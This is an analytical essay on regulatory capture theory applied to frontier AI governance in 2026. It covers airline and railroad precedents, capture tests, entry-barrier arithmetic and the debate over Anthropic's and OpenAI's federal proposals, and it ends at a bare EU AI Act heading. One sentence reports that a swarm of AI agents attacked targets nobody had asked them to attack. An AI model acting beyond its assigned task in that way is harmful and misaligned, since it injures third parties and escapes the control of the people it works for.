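# Regulatory capture and the governance of frontier AI

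## What regulatory capture means and how it can be proved

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry acts to steer its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The usual American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), the federal agency that from 1938 decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), pointed out that no new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier) had been allowed to start up since the board was created. Passengers paid higher fares as a result, and Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that some were 50 to 100 percent above what airlines would have charged without the board.

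The evidence that the airlines captured the board is mixed. Kahn, in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?*, recalled that for almost six years the board refused, as a matter of policy, to hear any application for a change of routes. Yet the trunk airlines earned an average of only 3 percent on equity in the first half of the 1970s, a poor return if the board was running a cartel for them. The airlines had lobbied for the board's creation in the 1930s, but that does not show that they caused its decisions thirty years later. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), the standard modern book on the subject, calls the board probably the closest thing in American history to a proven case, but still describes proof of the industry's part in it as elusive.

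### The definition

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a result or process in which regulation, in law or in application, moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward what the industry wants. This shift must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

Anyone who alleges capture has to show that policy moved toward what companies wanted, and so has to say where it stood, or should have stood, beforehand. Companies' comfort with a rule isn't enough, because the rule may have suited them from the first draft. The accuser also has to show a pattern, since one generous exemption may only mean that the other side lost an argument. Finally, the accuser has to show that companies pushed for the shift knowingly. An industry can also benefit from regulation through bureaucratic drift, coincidence or error, or because a rule that serves the public also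 suits the industry. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are a much more common mistake.

The definition covers legislatures as well as agencies. "Industry" is partly shorthand, because labour unions and activist groups can influence regulation to serve their own interests in the same way.

### Material, information and cultural capture

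Material capture works through rewards and threats. An official may hope for a job, or a legislator for campaign money. A regulator may also back off because a company threatens to sue, start a political fight or stop cooperating. Economists have studied the rewards most. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, for example, modelled a firm that pays a regulator to withhold information. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of their book, judge that buying officials outright is unusual in the United States and that unspoken deals are far more typical. But Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture* (2013), reviewed the political science literature and found hardly any solid proof that material capture exists. Engstrom also noted that concentrated interests often lose, "sometimes spectacularly".

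In information capture, a company controls what regulators know. It can withhold results, select the flattering ones, or send an agency more paper than its staff can read, which is the tactic the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory centres on. Even without such tactics, an agency that needs specialised knowledge from business may reach decisions that favour business while pursuing the public interest, as the political scientist Nolan McCarty showed in work that Moss and Carpenter summarise. The public may still be better off than under a ban or no rule at all. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of Moss and Carpenter's book, Wallach objects that McCarty assumes firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. That assumption fits AI developers poorly because, like regulators, they learn much of what a model can do by testing it.

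In cultural capture, officials come to see matters as the industry does, even if it offers them nothing, because they identify with its people, defer to their status or know them personally. The legal scholar James Kwak made this argument about financial regulators. Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from persuasion, and to Engstrom it begins to look like the ordinary marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win. Carpenter and Moss hold it to the same standard as every other kind of capture. A change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harmed the public and firms set out to bring it about. According to Wallach, Kwak recognises that his version may not meet this standard.

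### Too much regulation, or too little

Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to use the state to keep rivals out. This kind of capture produces more regulation than the public needs, in the form of entry barriers, which are costs or rules that burden newcomers more than established firms. Capture can also produce too little regulation. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, organised firms get officials to write, apply or enforce a rule less strictly than lawmakers intended or than would best serve the public. Their possible examples include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking agencies exempted national banks and federal savings institutions from state mortgage laws, a displacement of state law known as preemption.

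Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably the more common of the two, because most firms today would rather cut the cost of compliance than keep competitors out of their market. Judge Richard Posner, a contributor to their book, agrees that this shift has happened and concludes that it might be clearer to retire the word "capture". Moss and Carpenter keep the word, but they caution that a charge of capture is harder to sustain when elected politicians deregulate by legislation than when an agency quietly stops enforcing its rules, because voters may have approved the legislation.

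An AI company could, for example, want both a licence too expensive for start-ups and a shield from liability for itself. We therefore learn little from knowing that a company supports or opposes "regulation" unless we know which regulation it means.

Capture also varies in how much damage it does. Moss and Carpenter express this in a short inequality. Let B stand for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, C for the loss that capture causes, and η for the smallest net benefit that makes a policy worth having. Without capture, the policy is worth having if

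B − K ≥ η.

Capture is strong when it reverses that result, so that

B − K − C < η,

and weak when C is too small to do so. Suppose a testing rule for AI models prevents harm worth 100, costs 40 to run, and η is zero. If company pressure destroys 30 of the benefit, the rule still leaves the public 30 better off and the capture is weak. If pressure destroys 70, the public is 10 worse off than with no rule.

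Weak capture calls for repair, while strong capture may justify repeal or, where the capture was corrosive, replacing the rule or agency with something tougher. The right response doesn't depend only on the amount of pressure, because a very valuable rule can lose much of its value and still be worth keeping, while a small loss may make a marginal rule not worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare.

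### The capture test

Carpenter and Moss list three things that a claim of capture ought to establish. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds the material for a fourth. Generations of researchers have found that policy correlates with an industry's wishes, Carpenter observes, and few of them have excluded other reasons for the correlation. Put as questions, the test runs:

1. What did the public interest require?
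2. Did policy move away from that, and toward what the industry wanted?
3. Did the industry act, with intent, to bring about the move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it?
4. Does something else explain the move?

Suppose a state legislature passes a law requiring anyone who trains an AI model above a compute threshold (a set amount of training computation) to obtain an independent safety test before release. The state's technology agency drafts a rule that leaves the testing to third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer). Four months later, the final rule lets developers run the tests themselves and submit a summary.

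The first two questions are easy to answer here. The statute uses the word "independent", the final rule is further from that standard than the draft was, and the change saves developers money and time. The third question takes more investigation. Suppose three developers filed comments in favour of self-testing, their staff met the agency nine times, and a sentence in the final rule matches one company's comment word for word. This evidence would show action and intent, and make the causal claim plausible.

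The fourth question could still undo the case for capture. The agency may have surveyed the evaluators and found only two with the staff to do the work. A new governor may have ordered every agency to cut compliance costs, or university laboratories may have asked for the same change. The order of events would help settle this. An internal memo that proposed self-testing before the first company comment arrived would be evidence against capture. A memo recording that evaluators had plenty of capacity, followed by a meeting at which a company threatened to stop sharing its models with the state, would be strong evidence of material capture. Even so, this would be one decision, and the definition requires a pattern, so one would also have to look at the agency's next rules and whether it ever enforced this one. Engstrom suspects that researchers have often looked in the wrong place, studying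 rulemaking because it leaves a public record, while decisions not to enforce mostly leave none.

Poor design can also be mistaken for capture. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled AI regulation as a game between the developer of a base model and a company that adapts it for a particular use. In their model, badly formulated minimum requirements can lower overall safety, because the base model's developer relies on the safety work that the law requires of the other company and does less of its own. Such a law might look as if industry had written it, even if the legislature had simply made a mistake.

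### Why influence is not enough

Scholars have long treated motive as proof of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission set up to supervise the railroads would in time come to share their views, so the wise course was to use it. Later writers repeatedly quoted this letter as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter is a prediction by an interested party. It contains no evidence of what the commission later did.

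Looking at who gains from a rule is not much more reliable. Stigler recommended this method, deducing a policy's true purpose from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll answered that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped pressing for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they complied with them, and presumed that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms would also have stopped pressing because of inertia or broad public support for the limits.

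Some well-known claims of regulatory capture have not held up when researchers re-examined them. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, supposedly to protect existing stations from competition. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and, in Wallach's account, found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to give up spectrum. Broadcasters were split, and some were among the strongest supporters of expansion. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, is a harder case because investigators documented bribery and excessive gifts there. Christopher Carrigan nonetheless found a broad public consensus behind the agency's preference for energy production, so the misconduct does not explain that preference.

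Successful lobbying raises the same problem. Susan Webb Yackee, another contributor to the book, inferred capture of the US Department of Transportation from an industry's heavy and consistently successful participation in its rulemaking. Wallach objects that the data would look identical if business had won the arguments on their merits. Some writers on AI use "capture" even more loosely. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) counted 249 instances of "corporate capture" in 100 articles published around four AI policy events. Such a count can show where companies apply pressure, but it can't establish what policy would have been without that pressure.

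### The disputed public interest

Everything above depends on what the public interest is, and people disagree about that. One tradition identifies it with what democratic majorities, or their representatives, repeatedly decide. Another calculates it from costs and benefits. Carpenter and Moss choose neither, and ask only that anyone who alleges capture give a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong.

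That is a modest demand, but critics doubt that people will meet it. Engstrom says that virtually any policy can be framed as serving the public interest. Wallach thinks the word "capture" appeals to people because it spares them the effort. Once someone calls an agency captured, anyone who defends its policy looks like a tool of special interests. Wallach gives the example of tobacco, where one chapter of the book treats the US Food and Drug Administration's attempt at regulation in the 1990s as a victory over capture. But in the 2000s the cigarette company Philip Morris lobbied for regulation by that agency, and it is easy to suppose that it hoped to keep new competitors out.

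People disagree about whether AI safety regulation serves the public, so they also disagree about what counts as capture. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, in which sincere campaigners win a restriction and less sincere parties profit from it. The name comes from bans on Sunday liquor sales, which both groups had reason to like. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the existing law of fraud, negligence and contract can handle AI, and that new AI statutes will tend to entrench incumbents. On that view, the public benefits when a safety bill dies in committee. Someone who believes that advanced models could help to kill large numbers of people will see the same event as corrosive capture, and evidence about lobbying cannot settle which of them is right.

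Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests avoiding part of this problem by using as the benchmark the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. Capture then means that special interests have pushed policy away from that intent and toward the industry's advantage. This replaces the analyst's own opinion with a text that elected officials voted for, and judges have long experience comparing agency decisions with such texts. This benchmark made the invented testing rule easy to assess.

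A statute can't serve as the benchmark before it exists, and much of the political fight over frontier AI is about what the statute should say or whether there should be one. An enacted statute can also be a product of capture. Stigler's classic examples, weight limits on trucks and occupational licensing, were mostly the work of legislatures. For a pending bill, the available substitutes are its sponsors' stated purpose, the advice of any expert body the legislature commissioned, and earlier drafts. All are weaker benchmarks than a statute, and a first draft may simply have been bad policy. Any finding of capture that rests on one of them is therefore conditional. Evidence that industry weakened a first draft, for example, shows capture only if the public needed what the draft offered.

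### Why AI might be prone to capture

Frontier AI companies train models at or near the limit of current capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. No single body governs these companies. The European Commission's AI Office supervises what the EU AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. In the United States, California and New York have passed safety laws, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models but is not a regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests keeping the institute separate from an independent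 regulator, which it would supply with expertise, given the worry that regulatory powers would hamper its work with the companies.

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson, citing Metcalf, traces the danger to fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as the computation used to train it, may quickly go out of date and be difficult to update. Whoever updates them will need information that developers have first. A few very rich companies, each with a lot at stake in a single rule, can also organise far more easily than the millions of people whom the rule might protect a little.

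These are reasons to expect attempts at capture, and perhaps successful ones, but they are not evidence about any particular law. In the classic theory, capture also depends on a public that pays no attention or cannot trace outcomes back to officials, and this condition may not hold for AI. The public does pay attention to AI. In a Pew poll that the R Street Institute cites, 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, while only 25 percent rated its benefits as high.

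## AI companies that ask to be regulated

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his own. He proposed, in New York Times wording quoted by the economics website Econlib, "an agency that issues licenses for the development of large-scale A.I. models", along with safety rules and tests that a model would have to pass before release. Congress did not create the agency. Econlib took the proposal as a bid for regulatory capture, because a company could stay profitable by having the government limit the number of its rivals instead of by continuing to innovate.

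A company that wants protection from rivals and a company that fears its own technology may give the same testimony, especially if the second would fall behind rivals if it slowed down alone. The terms a company asks for are more informative than its testimony, because they determine which companies a rule would bind and what those companies would get in return.

### From licences to a speed limit

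The requests of 2026 went further than Altman's. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal legislation eight days apart. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's plan and found that it specified preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depended on. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for regular risk reports, at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer, and preemption limited to the safety functions the federal law would cover. In an essay of the same name, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described political institutions as slow-moving. He wanted binding rules, and Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he thought the government should block or reverse the release of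 models that failed high safety standards.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax.

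A month later Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would make developers use outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft set no standards or licences for evaluators and let them certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of not blocking it. Both bills would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Anthropic's would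 also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim found the draft better than FRONTIER on company security and on the risks of automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that some newer ideas, such as pacing, were not yet ready to be written into one. He conceded that the wording on preemption was not precise enough and said Anthropic would revise it.

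On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles for federal legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of the provisions word for word:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
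- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, but only through a defined administrative process.
- **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
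- **Pacing.** Above certain capability thresholds, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

According to Parekh's summary, the plan would bind only companies at or near the frontier. It was stricter than the leaked draft on all three points that had drawn the most criticism in October. Licensed testers replaced self-certified ones, and the government could block a model. Amodei also wrote, in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, which most state laws could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. But whoever writes the bill would decide its definitions and exceptions. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build advanced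 AI first.

### What an industry can get from the state

Suspicion of AI companies that ask to be regulated owes much to Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry generally acquires its regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. The state can coerce people, which even the largest company cannot lawfully do, and an industry can profit from this power in four ways.

The most obvious benefit an industry can get from the state is money. US airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, in some cases without carrying any mail. The state can also keep out new rivals, or suppress or promote other products that affect the industry's sales. Butter producers, for instance, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Finally, the state can fix prices, which helps even an industry that already controls entry, because a cartel with many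 members has trouble policing itself.

Stigler thought that an industry usually prefers control over entry to cash. His example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, and the existing ones would have had to share it. Companies that already have a quota or licence can keep it to themselves. Stigler thought an industry would prefer cash if its supply couldn't expand much, because few newcomers would arrive to share the money.

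This exception matters for frontier AI. Few companies can afford a frontier training run with or without a licence, so a licence would protect the leaders less from one another than from cheaper developers just behind them. A rule could also affect a substitute, since models that anyone can download for free compete with paid access to closed ones. Stigler noted, though, that entry into some trades, such as domestic service, is very hard to control. An American licence would have similar trouble with models that foreign developers publish online.

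Stigler argues that small groups win these contests because of how people vote. Elections are infrequent and cover many issues at once. A citizen who loses a few dollars to a quota would spend more than that learning about it, while a refiner has good reason to follow it closely. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone else, and can't count on public gratitude to offset them. Larger groups are also harder to organise, because each member can leave the work to the others.

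Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, the limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where railroads had less to fear because their average haul was longer, and where more of the highways had a good surface. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But a legislature that cared only about its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better surfaces. The test shows that organised interests mattered, but not how far they moved the limits from what the public needed.

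He also named three limits on what an industry can get. First, small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to receive more than their share. Under the oil quota, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Second, regulatory procedure is expensive. One study he cited found that federal review added 5 to 6 percent to the price of natural gas sold across state lines. Third, outsiders, such as small towns that want a television channel or an unprofitable railway line, also have a say in political decisions.

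Defenders of AI safety laws often cite their exemptions for small developers, but an exemption is not enough to show that a law is free of capture. On Stigler's theory, a law that large companies had obtained for themselves might well exempt small firms too. Judging whether a law is captured therefore also requires looking at what the exempt companies can do.

### Peltzman's vote-counting politician

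In Stigler's version one group wins the auction and everyone else pays. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned the argument into a model and found that even the winner gets less than it wants. A politician in this model chooses a policy to maximise a majority M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of potential voters, and n is the number who benefit from the policy. A beneficiary supports the politician with probability f, which rises with g, the net benefit to each beneficiary. Someone who pays for the policy opposes the politician with probability h, which rises with t, the tax rate the policy imposes, usually as a higher price. B is the wealth taxed, and it shrinks as t rises.

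The politician does best where

f_g = h_t / (B + t·B_t).

The subscripts denote rates of change. The left side is the votes the politician gains by transferring one more dollar to the beneficiaries, and the right side is the votes lost by raising that dollar from everybody else. If the left side is larger, the politician gains votes overall by giving the industry more. The term B + t·B_t is the extra money that a slightly higher tax would collect from each payer. An industry with complete control would raise the tax until this term fell to zero. But f_g and h_t are both positive, so the term must be positive too, and the politician stops raising the tax before that point.

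Suppose each customer buys 100 − t units when regulation adds t dollars to the price. The industry collects t(100 − t) from each customer, which is greatest at a markup of $50. Suppose also that, in arbitrary units, each extra dollar for the industry gains the politician one vote and each extra dollar of markup loses t votes. The condition becomes 1 = t/(100 − 2t), so the politician chooses a markup of about $33. If customers become twice as hostile, so that each extra dollar of markup loses 2t votes, the markup falls to $25.

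In Peltzman's model, a politician can also divide each side, taxing some producers while most of them benefit, or subsidising the price for some consumers. Because the model predicts that nobody gets everything, a company that loses a clause or has to pay something under the final law may still have captured the law.

The model also allows an explanation without capture. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that voters expressed unhappiness about AI in the November midterm elections and that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill. If voters want a safety law, a politician gains from passing one whether or not any company asks for it.

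### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle proposed the theory of bootleggers and Baptists to explain how an industry can get a rule that it could not decently ask for in public. In a campaign to ban Sunday liquor sales, Baptists give legislators a moral argument to repeat. Bootleggers, who would have no legal competition that day, help more quietly, and the two groups don't have to meet. Reason applies the phrase to much of American regulation, including the Interstate Commerce Commission's control of prices and entry and the environmental rules of the 1970s.

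Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the comparison to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government protected a cartel of AI vendors from start-ups and open-source competition. The R Street Institute goes further, arguing that such a coalition produces the same result as direct industry lobbying.

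That last claim is too strong, since it assumes that the Baptists do not read the bill. Both groups want a rule, but they want different things from it, and bootleggers gain most from the clauses that Baptists neglect. In October 2026 the Baptists read Anthropic's draft closely. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that it made him "viscerally angry". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes. Such a coalition gives companies little cover if its sincere members will denounce them over the details.

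Yandle's theory also works best when the moral and commercial motives belong to different people. Amodei has warned about AI for years and runs a company that sells it, so he could have both, and trying to find his true motive is unlikely to settle anything.

### A fixed cost and three budgets

The charge that safety rules keep out competitors depends on calculations that its supporters rarely make. In a hypothetical example, a law requires tests, audits and reports that cost every covered developer $10 million. Three developers have training budgets of $20 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and each expects a profit, before compliance costs, equal to 25 percent of its budget.

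| Training budget | Compliance cost as a share of budget | Profit before the rule | Profit with no exemption | Profit with an exemption below $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | $5 million | −$5 million | $5 million |
| $100 million | 10% | $25 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | $250 million | $240 million | $240 million |

Without an exemption, the smallest developer would lose money, so it stays out. The rule excludes anyone who expects to earn less than the $10 million cost of compliance, which here means any developer with a budget below $40 million. The largest developer gains only if the missing rival would have taken more than $10 million of its profit. If it would have lost $15 million to competition, the rule leaves it $5 million better off, but if it would have lost only $3 million, the law it lobbied for leaves it $7 million worse off.

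The exemption lets the smallest developer back into the market, but it does not help the developer with $100 million, whose budget is not below the threshold. If legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, the rule would bind only the billion-dollar developer. A company of that size that had asked for the law would then pay to comply with it and get no protection from competitors.

An exemption can still hold small companies back as they grow. A developer that spends just under the $100 million threshold makes a profit of almost $25 million. If it spends slightly more, compliance costs cut its profit to $15 million, and it has to spend $140 million before its profit returns to $25 million. Some developers would sensibly stay below the threshold, which would suit the companies above it.

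AI rules can also come to cover smaller developers over time. Many use a compute threshold, and a training run of a given size costs less as computation gets cheaper. If the price of a run at the threshold falls from $100 million to $20 million, the smallest developer to cross it faces a compliance cost equal to half its budget. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, made this kind of objection to Anthropic's draft bill, which counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) that Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected the draft to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

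That is a good objection to a fixed threshold but a weaker one to regulation as such, since Congress could raise the threshold as the frontier moves or exempt companies by revenue. Some bills already apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden, and concludes that one should look more at what AI companies experience than at the wording of any bill.

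The speed limit in Amodei's November plan, unlike a fixed cost, delays the developer with a significantly more capable model by 60 to 90 days while competitors further back can carry on. It is therefore hard to see as an entry barrier. The testing and reporting duties could be one if the definition of a frontier company were loose enough.

### The accusation, from several directions

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture through lobbying. Meta was releasing its models for anyone to download, which could have become difficult if developing large models required a licence. Two years later Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering.

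These accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would have to comply, and Meta was competing with the companies that LeCun accused. This doesn't make them wrong, but anyone who discounts Amodei's arguments because of his shareholding should discount theirs too.

People with less at stake, on both left and right, also make this complaint. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to devise the rules. *Against AI regulatory capture*, a conservative column printed in The Alpena News in September 2026, compares the companies' proposals with the airlines' hold over the Civil Aeronautics Board. It argues that a company that cannot repeal a law takes control of the people who enforce it.

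Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that industry does not need to capture such rules because they came from industry in the first place. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* suggests how this happens. Lawmakers know little about AI, so they turn for help to the companies they mean to regulate, and those companies often end up writing the rules.

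Carney's version is more plausible for frontier AI than the story of a captured agency, because there is no federal licensing agency to capture. It is also harder to prove, because capture means that policy moved, and a rule that industry wrote from the start has no earlier position to move from. In this case, however, Anthropic's draft can be compared with a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced three months before the draft became public. The company's provisions on evaluators and on blocking a model were weaker than the bill's. If Congress had adopted them, critics could reasonably have claimed that the company had shifted the law in its own favour.

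The differences would have protected Anthropic from the government, rather than creating the entry barriers that companies are usually said to seek from regulation. Self-certified evaluators would cost a start-up less than licensed ones, and a court that is reluctant to block models protects small developers too. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. This would be corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens a rule. A company can reasonably fear arbitrary officials, but the draft addressed that fear by making it harder for any official to stop a dangerous model.

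Amodei's defenders point to his consistency. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha observes that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and still makes them now that Anthropic leads. This is decent evidence that he believes them, but weaker evidence that Anthropic gains nothing from them, since a company in second place benefits when the leader has to slow down.

Anthropic has also accepted some delays in advance. It promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He expects that the 14-day wait,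 if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not think the company was giving up much.

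A company that already bears these costs would also gain from a law that imposed them on its competitors, and the public may gain too. If every company would prefer to be careful but none can do so alone and stay competitive, only a rule that binds all of them will change what they do.

### Slowing down together

Competitors who agree with each other to hold back their products risk breaking US antitrust law, which is partly meant to stop companies from restricting output and raising prices. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a reprint of the Alpena News column, says the companies should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law so that they can form a cartel.

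The worry fits Stigler's fourth benefit well. Cartel members are always tempted to cheat, and a government that punishes cheating solves that problem for them. Companies that agreed to slow down would face the same temptation, and embedded evaluators would make it possible to verify a cartel as well as a safety agreement. A slower frontier could also let each company sell its current model for longer before a rival's model replaced it.

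But a developer could sell its new model to the public while it waited to use the model for research, so customers would not face the immediate shortage that a cartel creates. They would lose some later improvements. Whether that loss is justified depends on how dangerous the faster route is, and antitrust law is poorly suited for deciding that.

The risk also depends on who sets the pace. If a statute fixes a waiting period and an agency enforces it, the companies don't need to agree on anything among themselves. An antitrust exemption that let them negotiate the pace in private would be far more dangerous, because the same people could discuss prices or customers in the same meeting. Amodei's November plan would set its speed limit by statute, which answers much of the objection, but companies could still lobby the agency over the length of the wait.

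### What the government has adopted

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither Altman's licence nor any of the 2026 plans. The White House had adopted a much weaker accord, which company executives and President Trump signed on 29 September and described as "morally binding". Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Amodei views it more favourably and says it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

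The proposals fail the capture test at the second question, because what the public interest requires is in dispute and the best available benchmark is a pending bill. The third question is easier, because the companies plainly acted with intent when they testified, published frameworks and circulated a draft. But federal law did not move toward what they wanted. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, which suggests that the companies have not captured Congress.

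The accord comes closer to capture, since it gives companies public approval for supervising themselves. But there was no federal testing requirement for it to weaken, and the administration might have chosen an accord without sanctions whatever the companies wanted, since Trump had dismissed calls for regulation and his administration prefers light regulation. Evidence that officials had planned something stricter and dropped it at the companies' request would strengthen the case for capture.

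Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill they pass will have to survive a presidential veto. This strengthens the bargaining position of opponents of strict rules. If the final text lets evaluators certify themselves, one could compare it with the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft, and ask who requested the change. If the text instead includes licensed testers and a power to block models, Anthropic will have got much of what Amodei asked for in November, and critics who call it capture will need to show that it harmed smaller developers or the public.

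## Lobbying over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

Unlike Congress, the European Union has passed a law that covers frontier AI, so one can compare the law's successive drafts with what companies asked for. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend the proposal, and negotiators from all three bodies then agree on a final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The AI Act went through this process from 2021 to 2024.

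### The first draft and OpenAI's white paper

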